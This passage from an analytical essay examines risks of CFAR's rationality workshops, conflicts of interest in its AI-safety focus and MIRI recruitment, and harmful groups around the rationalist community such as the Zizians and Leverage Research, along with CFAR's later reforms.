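Another commenter took a job they disliked because they had lost an argument about doing good. A D. H. Lawrence novel, not CFAR, persuaded them that life was too short to be miserable. CFAR later indirectly helped them accept that they did want to improve the world.

Six months to a year after CFAR began running workshops, a participant had a manic episode a couple of weeks after attending one. Salamon thought the workshop had plausibly helped trigger it, and said that meditation retreats, philosophy courses and going away to university occasionally seem to have the same effect. Some guests would have episodes even if the workshops did no harm. If one in 500 people of the guests' usual age had a serious episode each year (an invented figure), about four of CFAR's 1,900 guests would have one in the year after a workshop. There seems to be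 no published count of actual episodes to compare with this.

Salamon guessed that workshops were good for people who came from a stable life and returned to it. She was less sure about people who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area without a job, family or other anchor and were searching for meaning. She thought workshops had been a "gateway drug" to less carefully vetted ways of tinkering with one's own mind.

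### Teaching reasoning with a conclusion in mind

CFAR adopted AI safety as its focus in December 2016. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, it used the heading "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", apparently meaning that it would make people's beliefs more accurate rather than spread a message.

A lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first programmes, and donated to it since, remained worried that if the staff thought AI risk was the most important problem and mostly met people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported that view. The lawyer also pointed out that only specialists can judge progress on AI risk, whereas anyone can check the global temperature. If CFAR trained those specialists to see it as a source of wisdom, there might be few people left who would tell CFAR it was failing.

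Salamon replied to such critics in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016). She wrote that CFAR could give participants all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading, and introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint. She added that CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if participants knew the method behind it. An exercise would fail this demanding standard if it made people worry about AI only while they didn't know that the staff had chosen it for that purpose.

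These commitments protect individual participants, but the lawyer's main worry was about which methods CFAR would keep. Suppose CFAR tries 20 exercises that don't improve reasoning, and by chance 10 make people more worried about AI and 10 less worried. Staff who take growing worry as a sign of clear thinking will keep the first 10. They could then present both sides honestly at every workshop and still teach a course that pushes people towards worry. Salamon later admitted that AIRCS featured internal double crux largely because it persuaded people, which suggests that something like this happened.

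A supporter of the new focus argued that people can plan together more easily when they know that everyone in their group is committed to AI safety. That is a good reason to have such a group, but it doesn't make the group's teaching accurate. Another reader, commenting on Salamon's 2020 essay, suggested that the same sort of bias affects beliefs about the risk. In this reader's view, safety researchers outside the main AI institutions feel more important if those institutions can't solve the problem themselves, while researchers inside them have the opposite bias.

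### A workshop that was also a job interview

AIRCS created a more immediate conflict of interest, because MIRI used the workshops to assess possible recruits. One participant, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, published an account of a workshop he attended while waiting to hear about an internship. He had already completed an online quiz and two interviews, and MIRI had paid him well for a two-day programming task.

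Staff asked participants to practise CFAR's techniques on a personal problem. His problem was that he needed a job, and the people helping him could influence whether he got one. The workshop also included *circling*, a group exercise in which people describe what they are feeling, and he understood that he was expected to be as honest as possible in front of a potential employer. He had to fill in a feedback form before he knew whether MIRI would hire him. He said he doubted that AI was as dangerous as the staff believed, and a MIRI employee told him his questions showed that he didn't really understand the risks. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop. He was still glad he had gone, and praised the staff for making sure that participants could cope with frightening ideas.

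The recruiter replied that the workshop had indeed made the difference. MIRI had taken a risk on a clever programmer with little background in AI safety, and it hadn't worked out. The recruiter agreed that the arrangement was awkward but thought he had warned the participant about it, and he disputed the participant's description of circling. Salamon answered that AIRCS was only partly a recruitment programme, and that staff kept making small adjustments in response to feedback.

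Another staff member wrote in 2025 that the workshops were explicitly recruitment programmes and circling took up about a quarter of the content. Staff could spend days in deeply personal conversation with someone, then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that the person wasn't good enough. This instructor thought they had handled the tension well overall and knew of no participant they had exploited.

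The participant's lack of background could also explain why MIRI rejected him, so his account doesn't show that his doubts were the reason. But a candidate who hears that sceptical questions are a sign of misunderstanding has a motive to stop asking them. This makes it hard to tell whether someone who agrees is convinced or just wants the job. MIRI could have removed this motive by deciding whom to hire before the workshop.

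In 2025, a former CFAR instructor made the broader accusation that some staff did not reliably put participants' interests first and often did not disclose their own aims. The instructor thought this had not been a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants, and gave few details, citing constraints on what they could say. Salamon disagreed. She said she had generally told participants about relevant aims, such as recruiting for AI safety, and that her mistakes concerned how groups come to share beliefs, not her duty to individuals. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the details. Disclosure is only a partial remedy, because someone who admits to a conflict of interest may be just as biased by it.

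### Harmful groups around the community

The most serious reports concern groups that CFAR did not run. These groups developed around the rationalist community, which formed around a series of essays by Yudkowsky on how to think. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), by Ozy Brennan, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. The article draws on ten interviews with people who had been associated with such groups. Brennan belongs to the community and knew some of the interviewees, which helped win their trust but makes the article less independent.

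The Zizians, the best known of the groups, have links to six violent deaths. The newsletter The Ruffian describes a gun battle in Vermont in which a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died. Brennan thinks the violence followed from an obscure version of decision theory, under which one should always escalate when threatened, but calls this account speculative because the group has no former members to interview. A man accused of murdering a witness against members of the group seems to have had little contact with its leader beyond reading the leader's blog, so the leader's personal control is a poor explanation in his case.

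At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, people practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was only briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. People who consult CFAR's inner simulator also look for what they really believe, but mostly about events they can later check. Some Leverage researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and later came to believe in the occult. Teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay healthier.

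The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, controlled what dissenters heard. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he consulted a few others and had one who agreed with him talk to the objector. The objector might hear one person defend the leader and never learn that three others had criticised him.

Brennan blames both the groups' ideas and their isolation. Rationalists value acting on their conclusions, even in unusual ways, and many distrust ordinary experts. People who distrust experts but can't work everything out alone may defer to a charismatic leader instead. Belief in an AI catastrophe can make this worse, because someone who expects humanity to die and lacks the skills to help may join any project that offers them a part in preventing it.

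This fits Salamon's idea of weakened defences, but it doesn't show that the ideas caused the harm. Many members of these groups were already mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or close to homelessness, and might have come to harm elsewhere. Vulnerability doesn't fully explain the harm either. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined a rationalist shared house, and he believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed, but he learned to program there and became less depressed. Brennan also distinguishes CFAR from the harmful groups, partly because it mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each.

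Nobody knows the rate of harm. Half a dozen groups could be many or few, depending on how many the community has produced and how often similar groups elsewhere cause harm. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways. To find out, researchers would have to count all the community's shared houses and projects, including the uneventful ones, and compare their rate of harm with that of meditation groups or student religious societies in the same region.

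Brennan advises people to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable or that nothing else matters. The argument for AI risk has several abstract steps, so this advice is some reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. It is a much stronger reason not to lie, abandon one's friends or use violence because of that estimate.

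### What CFAR changed

After the manic episode, CFAR learned the warning signs and took steps that Salamon says mostly succeeded in making further episodes less likely. By 2020 it was trying out new classes meant to help people reason about strange possibilities without losing their ordinary defences. Salamon had found that disoriented people benefited from talking to others who had been through the same thing.

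The influence of groups on their members' beliefs was harder to fix, and Salamon says this is more or less why CFAR took five years to reopen. Describing an experimental workshop in 2025, CFAR called people "organic wholes" and said it would try not to trample on that. *Upcoming CFAR workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay* sets aside the second half of the programme for fitting new skills into participants' existing skills and everyday lives. Salamon says she no longer approaches guests in "emergency mode" about AI. She also wants workshops to draw on other ways of thinking besides the pursuit of goals, such as pride in craftsmanship.

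She warns prospective guests that a workshop is somewhat risky compared with a weekend of tennis, and that many will leave at least a little changed, in ways that aren't all deliberate. She suspects that past workshops subtly damaged some people's skills or outlook in ways that were hard to track. She expects some of this to continue, though she hopes less often.

CFAR could track part of this damage with a questionnaire based on her list of disruptions, covering sleep, friendships, hobbies, honesty and willingness to disagree with experts. It could use the questionnaire in a waiting-list trial like the one suggested above for reasoning.
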